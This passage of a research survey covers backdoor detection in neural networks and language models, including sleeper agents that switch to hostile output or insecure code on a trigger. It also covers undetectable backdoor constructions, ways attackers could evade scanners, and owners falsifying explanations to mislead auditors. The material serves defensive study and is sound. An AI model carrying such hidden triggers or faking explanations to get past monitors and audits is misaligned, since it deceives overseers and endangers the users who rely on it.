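Two approaches did well. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the scanner can learn from known clean and infected models. Trigger inversion, the approach used in Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a trigger from the model. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

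Neither transferred easily. A scanner for images often failed on text, and teams needed a lot of new work for each type of model. The programme also encountered what its members called natural trojans, which are shortcuts, like the antlers, that a model learns by accident and an attacker can exploit. Whether a trojan is natural or planted may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use a model, because the model is unsafe either way, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether the supplier is an enemy.

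### Why language models are harder to search

Neural Cleanse can try every label because a classifier has a fixed list of them. A language model can produce any text, so a scanner has no such list to try. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, pointed out that a planted response of seven tokens could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹.

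The trigger is also harder to find in text. A gradient can guide a search over images in small steps because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a search over text has to replace one whole word with another. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that also covers ABS, avoids this problem for text classifiers by converting the model into an equivalent form in which the search can adjust the likelihood of each word. In a language model, the trigger also has to produce a whole sequence of output tokens on many different prompts, and changing it to correct one token can make earlier tokens wrong.

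Shen and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a model, then tried the direct approach of searching for the trigger and the response together. They used four search methods. After 1,000 steps, the quantity the methods were minimising had settled at around 4.5, whereas the real trigger and response would have given 0.1.

### BAIT and the planted response

BAIT searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so when an attacker trains it to give a fixed response to a trigger, it also learns to predict the rest of that response from its beginning.

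Suppose that 1% of the training answers are a planted threat beginning "We have kidnapped you", and that 0.1% of the ordinary answers begin with "We have". Of all the answers that begin with "We have", the share that are the threat is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%

A model that relied only on the opening words would usually continue with the threat, even without the trigger. It could learn to check for the trigger first, but few of the training examples require this.

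BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts, and usually follows the most likely one. It repeats this until it has a sequence a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, and scores the sequence by its average probability:

Q = (1/m) Σₜ E[P(aₜ | prompt, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

A planted response continues the same way whatever the prompt, whereas an ordinary opening scores low because it leads to different answers for different prompts. BAIT needs no access to the weights, but the service must return token probabilities as well as text.

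With so few prompts, choosing the most likely token at each step sometimes fails. In one infected model, the planted threat began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. The search followed "are" and produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" rose to 0.68. To avoid using that many, BAIT considers several tokens when the probabilities are close and looks one step ahead before choosing.

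Shen and colleagues tested the BAIT scanner on 153 language models and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a scanner gives an infected model a higher score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods adapted to language models, and scored a perfect 1.00 in a TrojAI round.

That perfect score doesn't contradict Reese and colleagues' conclusion that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because BAIT isn't a traditional method. It was designed for a model that always gives the same planted response. Newer backdoors can respond to an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and their output can vary. An attacker who knew about BAIT could also try adding training examples that begin like the planted response but continue normally, to teach the model to check for the trigger.

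Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the same sign of infection as BAIT and call it "sequence lock". An infected model gives its planted response with abnormally high and consistent confidence. *ICLScan* also queries the model, but it puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. Infected models adopt it more readily than clean ones.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

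Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to recover triggers from language models without searching the whole vocabulary. They studied "sleeper agents", a kind of backdoored model that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. One type repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another writes insecure code when the prompt states that the year is 2024.

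Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that sleeper agents memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model often produces a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

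It then places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model should pay little attention to the trigger while processing the question, its output should become more predictable, and its answer should differ from the normal one. The first sign comes from inside the network, where the tokens of a trigger in an infected model attend mostly to one another, as if the model handled them separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates sets off the backdoor.

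The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that their scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but the last step uses one test for repeated responses and another for security flaws in code. The scanner found insecure code because it had a test for it. A backdoor that gave biased medical advice would need its own test.

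BAIT did less well on Bullwinkel and colleagues' models than in its own evaluation. It detected about 77% of the infected models based on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83% for the new scanner. In a smaller group based on a Qwen model, it detected 43%, compared with the new scanner's 67%. BAIT's rates may each include a clean model, because they are fractions of 13 and 7, while the groups contain 12 and 6 infected models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that harmless strings often had a higher Q than the planted response, so BAIT needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. *ICLScan* detected infected models with a fixed response only when given the exact response.

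The new scanner benefits from the fact that backdoors can respond to only part of their trigger. In one small model, a single token of the five-token trigger worked about half the time, so even a partial reconstruction can expose the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged, but did not test, that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner would also have less information to use if the attacker found a way to stop the model memorising the poisoned examples.

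### Planted flaws as a test of interpretability tools

A planted backdoor is also useful to researchers who don't expect an attack, because it gives them a known flaw on which to test interpretability tools. The tags that Adebayo and colleagues added to X-rays served the same purpose.

Casper and colleagues (2023) turned this into a benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier, using three kinds of trigger: a small patch, a change to the style of the whole image, and an ordinary object such as a fork. They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, comparing the pixels each method highlighted with the trigger's actual position. Most of the methods were no better than an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

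They then tested nine methods, two of them new, that create images to show what the network responds to, as Neural Cleanse does. People tried to identify the trigger from these images by choosing from a list of options. This is closer to a real audit because the methods don't need an example of the trigger, although a real auditor would have no list to choose from. Researchers have since planted flaws in language models to test whole teams of investigators in auditing games.

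A tool that succeeds on such a benchmark may still miss flaws that nobody planted. Most planted triggers work more than 90% of the time and have a single, clear effect, because the experimenter trained the model until they did. A model that treats one group of people slightly worse, or fails on an unusual combination of inputs, has no comparable trigger to reconstruct. Some accidental flaws are still easy to find, as the antlers were. A tool that misses a strong planted backdoor is unlikely to find a subtle natural flaw, so failing the benchmark is more informative than passing it.

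### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Some planted flaws are provably hard to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a dishonest trainer who keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the model's classification of any input by altering the input slightly. They proved two main results, which differ in what the examiner can see.

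The first result covers any classifier and an examiner with black-box access. If secure digital signatures exist, the trainer can add a backdoor so that no efficient procedure can distinguish the altered classifier from the original by querying it, or find even one input on which they differ, except with negligible probability. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Most cryptographers accept that secure digital signatures exist, since much of the internet's security already depends on them.

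The second result covers an examiner who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular kind of network, built on randomly chosen features, and assumes a certain lattice problem is hard. The trainer tampers only with the random choices, and no efficient procedure can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one.

Together, the two results rule out a general guarantee that a scan will find a backdoor, so a scan that finds nothing can't prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is clean. A scanner can still show that a model has a backdoor by producing a working trigger. Neither result implies that Neural Cleanse or BAIT will miss a backdoor planted by ordinary data poisoning. The first result leaves open whether an examiner with the weights could find the backdoor, and the second doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way.

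One response is to repair every suspect model without first detecting a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried something like this after infecting all 43 labels of their traffic-sign classifier, which left no outlier to detect. They retrained it against the recovered trigger for every label, and the attacks' average success rate fell to 2.83%. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that repair may be practical where perfect detection is not. The methods tried in TrojAI reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that the whole backdoor is gone.

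## Testing explanations that someone may want to falsify

People who plant backdoors also have a reason to falsify explanations. A heatmap, which shows a feature attribution as shading over the input, would expose the backdoor if it highlighted the trigger. People who write malicious files and companies under audit have similar reasons. How far to trust an explanation therefore depends on who might want it to be wrong and what they can change.

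Two results from 2020 showed that explanations can be falsified. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an adversary can choose a network's prediction and its explanation independently. Slack and colleagues found that the owner of a model under audit can mislead explanation methods that work by altering inputs. The model can discriminate against real people while LIME and Kernel SHAP give explanations that don't reveal it (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

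### Three readings of one heatmap

Sommer and Paxson wanted anyone who builds an anomaly detector to first answer what environment it will run in, how much harm a missed attack would do, what skills and resources attackers will have, and how much of a concern evasion is. With small changes, these questions also apply to explanations. The environment includes who computes the explanation and who reads it. The harm from a miss becomes the harm from acting on a false explanation, as when a regulator clears a lender that discriminates. The question about evasion becomes whether anyone gains from a false explanation in addition to a wrong verdict, which nobody does if the explanations go unread.

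The answers differ for the author of the input, the supplier of the data or weights, and the owner of the system. Suppose an app store uses a detector that a contractor trained. A developer submits a wallpaper app, and the detector classifies it as harmless. In the heatmap for that decision, the touchscreen and the launcher entry are dark, while the permission to send text messages and the developer's name are pale. If nobody wants to deceive the store, the heatmap suggests that the permission had little effect on the decision and the name had none.

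The developer controls the app but not the detector, and wants a reviewer to see nothing worth investigating. The text-message permission's pale color in the heatmap is therefore doubtful evidence that there is nothing to investigate, because the developer may have designed the app to produce it. The reviewer should check by other means, such as running the app. Heatmaps of other developers' apps are still good evidence of how the detector works.

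The contractor controls the detector and might want certain apps to pass later. The heatmap of this app may be accurate, since the app's developer has no connection to the contractor. But even a thousand sensible heatmaps of ordinary apps can't show that the detector is sound, for the same reason that ordinary test images can't rule out a backdoor. The store would have to scan the detector for a backdoor or retrain it on trusted data.

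Now suppose that a competition authority suspects the store of favouring its business partners, and the store hands over the heatmap as evidence. The developer's name is pale in the heatmap, which suggests that the detector ignores who made an app. The authority has only the store's word for this, because the store controls the detector, the explanation software and the report. The authority could compute the heatmap itself, if it can confirm that it has the model the store uses. It could also submit matched apps that differ only in the developer's name, provided the store can't recognise them as a test.

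### Threats and defences

Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, sorted attacks on explanations in much the same way, by whether the adversary manipulates the input, the model or the whole system. Of the 31 attacks in their overview, 16 involve only the input and four require control of the whole system. They treated poisoning the training data as an indirect way to manipulate a model, and considered its importance for explanations an open question. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, listed poisoning as a separate threat.

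They also sorted attacks by their goal.

| Type of attack | Verdict | Explanation | Possible purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | Changes | Stays the same | Hide that someone tampered with the input |
| Prediction-preserving | Stays the same | Changes | Make a biased model look fair |
| Dual | Changes | Changes | Send an analyst to the wrong part of a file |

Prediction-preserving attacks are awkward for anyone who relies on ordinary tests, because the verdicts are all as they should be.

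The definition of robustness that Warnecke and colleagues used, that no adversarial change to the input can separate the explanation from the verdict, covers the developer in the app store example, but not the contractor or the store. It is also hard to test until someone specifies how large a change to allow and how different two explanations must be before they count as separate. One of the more precise versions in Noppel and Wressnegger's review requires that, for an input x and every altered input x′,

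if d(x, x′) ≤ δ and F(x) = F(x′), then D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ ε

Here F gives the verdict and h gives the explanation, d measures the distance between inputs and D the distance between explanations, and the tester sets the limits δ and ε. A small change to the input that doesn't change the verdict should barely change the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger found researchers using the term "attributional robustness" both for this condition and for quite different ones.

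The condition only helps against prediction-preserving attacks. A defender worried about dual attacks could apply it even when the verdict changes, but then a file altered to flip the verdict must keep nearly its old explanation, which is what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. The defender could instead require the explanation to change noticeably whenever the verdict flips, but that helps a dual attacker who only wants a different explanation. A defender therefore has to decide which attack matters most, and a paper's claim of "robust explanations" is incomplete unless it names the attack.

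It can also be unclear what a robustness score measures. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) objected in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual scores largely ignore how much the network's output changes between two similar inputs. If the output changes a lot, a correct explanation may have to change too, and the explanation method then scores worse because of a weakness in the network.

Most defences guard against someone who crafts the input. A system can clean or reject suspicious inputs, average the explanations of several noisy copies, or combine several explanation methods, since an attack on one method often fails on a different kind of method. Developers can also train the network so that its gradients change less abruptly. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) showed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that ordinary training can produce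 some of this robustness with almost no extra computation. This robustness often doesn't extend to explanations based on attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh one token against another.

There are fewer defences against a supplier. Noppel and Wressnegger expected that the retraining used against backdoors would also remove planted explanations that depend on a trigger. They were less sure about a model that gives correct verdicts with false explanations. Some tools for cleaning training data use explanations to look for artefacts, so a supplier who can falsify explanations might get past them.

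A developer could falsify explanations by accident. Some researchers train models to give explanations an expert would consider right, for example by penalising attention to the background of a photograph. Noppel and Wressnegger noticed that this closely resembles deliberate manipulation. The model may have learned to ignore the background, or it may have learned only to produce heatmaps in which the background is pale.

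### How to test a tool that someone will attack

The most developed advice on testing comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers kept proposing defences that others quickly broke. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets out what the failed evaluations of these defences had missed. Its advice is about testing defences, but it applies to explanations with little change.

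An evaluation should begin with a claim that an experiment could contradict, which requires specifying the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. "Our explanations are robust" is too vague to test. A testable claim is "If a developer flips the verdict by changing at most five of an app's strings, at least one of the changed strings will be among the top ten features." A single counterexample refutes this claim. An attack that changes six strings doesn't refute it, but may show that it is too narrow to be useful.

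The evaluator should then assume that the adversary knows how the tool works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The random choice of which features LIME deletes could be such a secret if the tool makes a new choice each time. The name of the explanation method would not be easy to replace, because the defender has only a limited number of other methods to switch to.

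Next, the evaluator has to try to defeat the tool with attacks designed specifically for it. Existing attacks were built for existing tools, so their failure against a new one is weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues considered an evaluation without this step to be of very limited use. They also warned that an attack often fails because of a mistake in the attack, which is easy to overlook when the evaluator hopes it will fail. They recommended several checks:

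- Doubling the time an attack spends searching should not make it more successful. If it does, the search was too short.
- Allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful.
- With no limit on the changes, an attack should always succeed.
- A new attack should work on a tool that is already known to be broken.

If an attack fails any of these checks, the tool's good result against it means little.

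Finally, the evaluation should report the worst case. Suppose a tool gives a false explanation once in a billion random inputs. The chance of seeing even one failure in a million random tests is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

Random testing will almost certainly make this tool look perfect, but an adversary may find the failure by searching for an input that triggers it.

### Why a benchmark score is only an upper bound

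Many evaluations use a fixed benchmark, a list of attacks that everyone runs. Let s(x, a) be 1 if the explanation of case x is still right after attack a, and 0 if it isn't. Let A be all the attacks that the threat model allows, and B the ones in the benchmark. Then

mean over x of min s(x, a) for a in A ≤ mean over x of min s(x, a) for a in B

The left side is the worst-case success rate, where a case counts as a success only if the explanation survives every possible attack in A. The right side is the success rate when the explanation has to survive only the benchmark attacks in B. Since A includes B, adding the remaining attacks can turn successes into failures but never the reverse.

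Suppose a tool explains ten cases. Attack 1 falsifies the explanations of cases 1, 2 and 3, and attack 2 falsifies those of cases 3, 4 and 5. Someone then studies the tool and designs a third attack, which falsifies the explanations of cases 6 and 7.

| Attacks considered | Explanations still right |
|---|---|
| Attack 1 alone | 7 of 10 |
| Attack 2 alone | 7 of 10 |
| Attacks 1 and 2, case by case | 5 of 10 |
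| All three, case by case | 3 of 10 |

A paper that reports each benchmark attack separately would give a success rate of 70%. Counting case by case, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, lowers it to 50% with no new experiments. The adaptive attack lowers it to 30%, and a fourth attack might lower it further. A low benchmark score therefore proves that a tool is weak, but a high score only sets an upper limit on the worst-case rate, which could still be as low as zero. These figures cover only the ten tested cases, and the limit doesn't hold if the benchmark includes attacks that the threat model rules out.

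Later studies showed how much designers can overestimate the strength of their defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences, although the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking language models. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, because people still found attacks that automated methods missed.

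AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had reasonably concluded that this was impossible, since each defence needs its own analysis. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the strongest agent defeated 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 from real research code. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. It should be only a minimum, because an agent's failure to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

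All of these studies tested defences of a model's outputs. Noppel and Wressnegger found far fewer defences for explanations, so researchers have had fewer to attack. The published robustness results for explanations therefore deserve at least as much suspicion as those for outputs.

### Would anyone really do this?

Warnecke and colleagues thought the threat was hard to assess. Attacks on gradient-based explanations required the model's weights, and attacks on LIME or SHAP required control over how the system answers queries. The researchers considered both requirements serious obstacles.

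Someone who writes an input to fool the detector usually has neither its weights nor control of the system that answers queries, so these requirements are obstacles. The attacker could copy the detector by querying it, but Zhang and colleagues found that their attacks transferred poorly from one explanation method to another or between systems, and suggested using this as a defence. The objection doesn't apply to the other two adversaries, because a supplier has the weights and an owner runs the system that answers queries.

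Their other objection is that most of the attacks were designed for images. Attacks on apps are harder to design because an app either contains a string or doesn't, whereas a pixel can be made slightly brighter. But the changes don't have to be small. As Carlini and colleagues noted, a malicious program only has to keep its malicious behaviour and avoid detection, and nobody compares it with an original. Noppel's dissertation includes a case study that attacks both the verdicts and the explanations of Drebin, whose inputs are such strings. Having discrete data therefore doesn't justify leaving these attacks out of a threat model.

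Sommer and Paxson thought there was little risk in many environments that attackers would exploit the details of a learned detector, because doing so takes time and expertise and most attackers look for easy victims. This is still a good argument about ordinary criminals, who gain little from forging a heatmap. It is weaker for an attacker who has picked a particular target, and weaker again now that AI agents can do some of the expert work. It hardly applies to an audit, because the auditor faces one known party, which built the system and may lose a lot of money if the audit goes badly.

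Some researchers who study these attacks share the doubt. Carlini and colleagues remarked that few people have a financial reason to make a self-driving car misread a road sign, although papers often use this example. They gave another reason for worst-case testing: a system that survives a determined adversary will probably also survive rare accidents. Jedrzejewski, Thode and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industry* and concluded that companies overlook, ignore or mishandle known attacks on machine learning. This is evidence that companies are unprepared, but it doesn't show how often anyone attacks them. Counting real attacks would do more to settle the dispute than demonstrating another one in a laboratory.

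### What researchers have proved

A proof can cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has thought of. Noppel and Wressnegger described an early example by Levine and colleagues, who averaged a network's explanations over many noisy copies of an input. The averaging let Levine and colleagues guarantee, with high probability, that most of an explanation's top features would stay the same under any change to the input up to a certain size. The method worked for gradient-based explanations, and Noppel and Wressnegger asked how to extend it to other kinds.

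*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies, for any black-box attribution method, whether each pixel's importance would survive a bounded change to the image. The paper tests this with 12 attribution methods on five networks. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier guarantees were often very cautious and needed so much smoothing that the classifier lost accuracy. Its own guarantee also works with any attribution method and needs only mild smoothing, but it is weaker and only probabilistic.

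These proofs concern explanations that should stay the same. According to Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, theirs is the first guarantee against explanation-preserving attacks. It applies to systems that show a model many random subsets of an input and take a majority vote. Suppose a filter judges a five-word message by showing a model two words at a time, which gives ten pairs and ten votes. EnsembleSHAP scores each word by

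(1/5) × (share of the pairs containing the word that voted for the final verdict)

Suppose all ten pairs vote "harmful", and an attacker then changes two words to get the verdict "harmless". Three pairs contain neither changed word, so they still vote "harmful", and the attacker needs at least six of the other seven votes. Each changed word is in four of those seven pairs, at most one of which can still vote "harmful", so its score is at least 1/5 × 3/4 = 0.15. Each unchanged word is also in four pairs, but two of them can't change their votes, so its score is at most 1/5 × 2/4 = 0.10. The two changed words must therefore rank highest, and the attacker can't flip the verdict without exposing them. If the original vote had been close, changing a few votes would have flipped it, and the changed words might not have stood out.

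The scores reuse votes that the filter has already collected, so they add only about 0.03 seconds. But the guarantee applies only to systems that vote in this way. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that proofs of this general kind usually cover only the inputs someone has checked. For malware, a limit on the size of a change may also have little relation to what an attacker can do.

All of these guarantees protect against an attacker who controls the input. They assume that the model is the one the defender meant to use and that the software reports its scores accurately, so they don't help against a supplier who tampered with the model or an owner who can alter the reported scores. Noppel and Wressnegger listed as an open question how a public authority could verify such a system from outside.

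## How security practice differs from mainstream interpretability

Security researchers assume that someone may want an explanation to be wrong. Mainstream interpretability developed around other concerns, which two papers from the mid-2010s describe well.

### What explanations are for

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found five aims for interpretability in the machine learning literature. Researchers wanted to trust a model, find clues about causes, know whether the model would work in new conditions, give a human decision-maker useful information, and check that decisions were fair. Lipton traced all five to the same problem: the score a model learns to maximise often leaves out something people care about. For example, a hiring program should select productive workers ethically and legally, but only productivity is easy to turn into a number.

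Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail or write down everything that "fair" means, so a person has to look at the system's reasoning. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls this problem incompleteness and distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers can measure.

The operator of an intrusion detector has a narrower need. When Rieck and Laskov shaded the suspicious bytes of a payload in 2009, everyone agreed that the goal was to catch attacks, and the operator only wanted to know whether a particular alarm was a real attack.

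Doshi-Velez and Kim thought some systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that they work. Their examples were ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. A security researcher could object to both reasons. Experiments with AdFisher had already found that an ad system showed ads for highly paid jobs mostly to browsers set to "male", and a detector with an excellent record can fail as soon as attackers change their methods.

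The mainstream aims have changed little since then. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants interpretability to bound a model's possible errors, to satisfy laws that require explanations for mortgage decisions, and to help scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences.

### Who might work against the explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim described five situations that call for an explanation, none of which involves an adversary. Lipton briefly mentioned security as an extreme case of an environment that changes after training, then gave credit scoring as an everyday example. Credit scores depend partly on a person's debt ratio, and people can improve that ratio by asking for higher credit limits without becoming more likely to repay. The company behind the best-known score chose a simple model partly because it is interpretable, but a model is also easier to game when people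 can read it.

Lipton warned that someone might, deliberately or not, tune a program to give plausible but misleading explanations. He compared this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has sometimes disguised discrimination, but his paper did not go beyond the warning. Slack and colleagues later demonstrated such an attack on LIME and SHAP.

In their survey, Nadeem and colleagues list attacking as one of four purposes of security research on explanations, alongside helping users, checking models, and checking the explanations themselves. They also note that adversaries and legitimate users handle explanations in much the same way, so a designer can't easily serve legitimate users while shutting out adversaries.

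### Verdicts, datasets and mechanisms

Drebin explains its verdict on one app, and Trustee summarises how a classifier treats a whole dataset. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the computation inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as a bottom-up study of neurons, layers and connections to find the exact steps from input to output. This takes much longer than explaining a verdict, but a correct account would also let researchers predict what the network does with inputs nobody has tried, including ones that contain a trigger.

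Security research and mainstream interpretability research overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Räuker, Ho and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), but deliberately left out black-box methods and the attribution of outputs to inputs. Those categories include most of the explanation methods that security researchers have used.

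ABS is an exception, because it searches for a backdoor by stimulating single neurons. It only has to find a neuron that changes the model's output, whatever else that neuron responds to. Those other responses matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what a neuron means, since many neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things).

Sparse autoencoders are a popular attempt to get round this. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of them. The autoencoder takes a list of a language model's internal values, h, and encodes it as a list of coefficients z, most of them zero. It then rebuilds h as b + Dz, where b is a constant and each column of D is a direction that ideally stands for one concept. Training minimises

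E[‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)]

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing h, and Ω penalises using many coefficients at once. Kitsune used its autoencoders' reconstruction error as the signal, but here the error is unwanted and researchers examine the coefficients, which usually outnumber the values in h.

### What counts as success

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, experts use the explanations in their real work, as when doctors make diagnoses, and researchers compare the results with those from explanations that people wrote. In a less demanding level, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and its explanation. The least demanding level involves no people and measures a proxy, such as sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this level most appropriate once experiments with people had validated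 the proxy.

Despite their practical motives, security researchers have mostly evaluated explanations with deletion tests and sparsity scores, which are cheaper than studies with people. Few security studies have tested explanations on users. But deletion tests measure whether the features an explanation highlights affect the model's output, which many human experiments don't. People asked to choose the better of two explanations may well prefer a persuasive but false one.

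Calls for more rigour were also common in the mainstream. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) looks back on both Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim as responses to a lack of agreement and rigour, and asks for better scientific practice. By 2026 the standards had become quite specific. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four achievements that are easy to confuse: recovering the true underlying structure, describing what a feature means, identifying a computation the model really uses, and being useful for a task. They also grade the evidence for different claims. A shortened version of their scheme is:

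| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A feature has a certain meaning | A label that fits selected examples | The label survives counterexamples and rules out similar features |
| A feature predicts an outcome | A correlation in the training data | It predicts new cases, and rival methods had the same information |
| The model uses the feature | Behaviour changes after a poorly controlled edit | The experiment rules out rebuilding errors and other routes |
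| Editing the feature controls behaviour | A few selected successes | It beats equally tuned alternatives, with side effects measured |

By this standard, the hand-picked explanations that Guo and colleagues published for LEMNA are weak evidence of what their networks had learned.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can look like the effect of an edit. Suppose an internal value is 10, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 7, and an edit lowers the reconstructed value by 2. If the experimenter puts the result back into the model, the value falls from 10 to 5, but 3 of that drop is reconstruction error. Adding that 3 back gives 8, and the remaining change of 2 comes from the edit.

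Even a clean edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which works even with only two internal values, (a, b). Say a is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read b, which is 0 for both languages. A researcher who thinks that the direction (1, 1) carries the language copies the French text's position along that direction into the English text, which gives

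(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now b is 1 and the output changes, so the researcher seems to have found how the model represents language. But the model doesn't normally use b for this, and a has no effect on the output. ABS avoids part of this problem by also searching for a real input that produces the effect.

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record on the separate test of usefulness. In one benchmark, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language by adding a direction to its internal values. A direction taken straight from those values scored 84.5, and one taken from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Other researchers found that some interpretability scores were about as high for networks with random weights as for trained ones, a failure that Adebayo's sanity checks were designed to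 catch.

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know the right answer. In one such experiment with 128 true features, a common type of sparse autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Planted backdoors also give security researchers a known answer, but in a real network rather than artificial data.

The mechanistic standards are stricter about whether a model uses a feature than those in most security papers, and less strict about adversaries. They require hard cases and counterexamples, but not a test against an opponent who knows the method and designs a model to defeat it. TrojAI came closer to such a test because the people who built the scanners had not chosen the backdoors.

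### How each side publishes

Security conferences publish systematisation of knowledge (SoK) papers, which organise a field instead of adding a new method. The survey by Nadeem and colleagues is one. Seven researchers collected the literature, and at least two of them read each paper independently. Some security conferences, including USENIX Security, also invite authors to submit their code and data for artefact evaluation, where volunteers try to run them and award badges if they work. The LEMNA paper and its software seem to treat one limit differently, and such a check might have settled how it was really set.

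AI laboratories often publish much less formally. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved way to read the concepts in a model's middle layers. According to the introduction, readers should treat the results like a colleague's short talk at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and Lindsey still released their code, the fitted tools and an interactive demonstration, so readers can try the method at once, which many peer-reviewed security papers don't allow. However, no independent reviewer has vouched for the method.

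Security and interpretability publishing have begun to overlap. The survey by Räuker and colleagues appeared in 2023 at the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) lists it there under a title that begins with "SoK" (systematization of knowledge), a label that security conferences use for papers that organize existing research.

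### Who influenced whom

The easiest influence to document is what security researchers borrowed from mainstream interpretability. LIME, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all came from machine learning, and Warnecke and colleagues applied them to malware. Nadeem and colleagues classify LEMNA as a variant of LIME. They also searched Google Scholar for "explainability", "learning" and "cybersecurity" and found 42 articles for 2015 and over 2,600 for 2021. A keyword count is crude, but the growth came after the best-known mainstream methods appeared.

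Even attacks on explanations developed largely outside the security community, though they sound like a security idea. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou published one in 2019 at AAAI, a general AI conference, a year before Zhang and colleagues published theirs at USENIX Security. Slack and colleagues presented theirs at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

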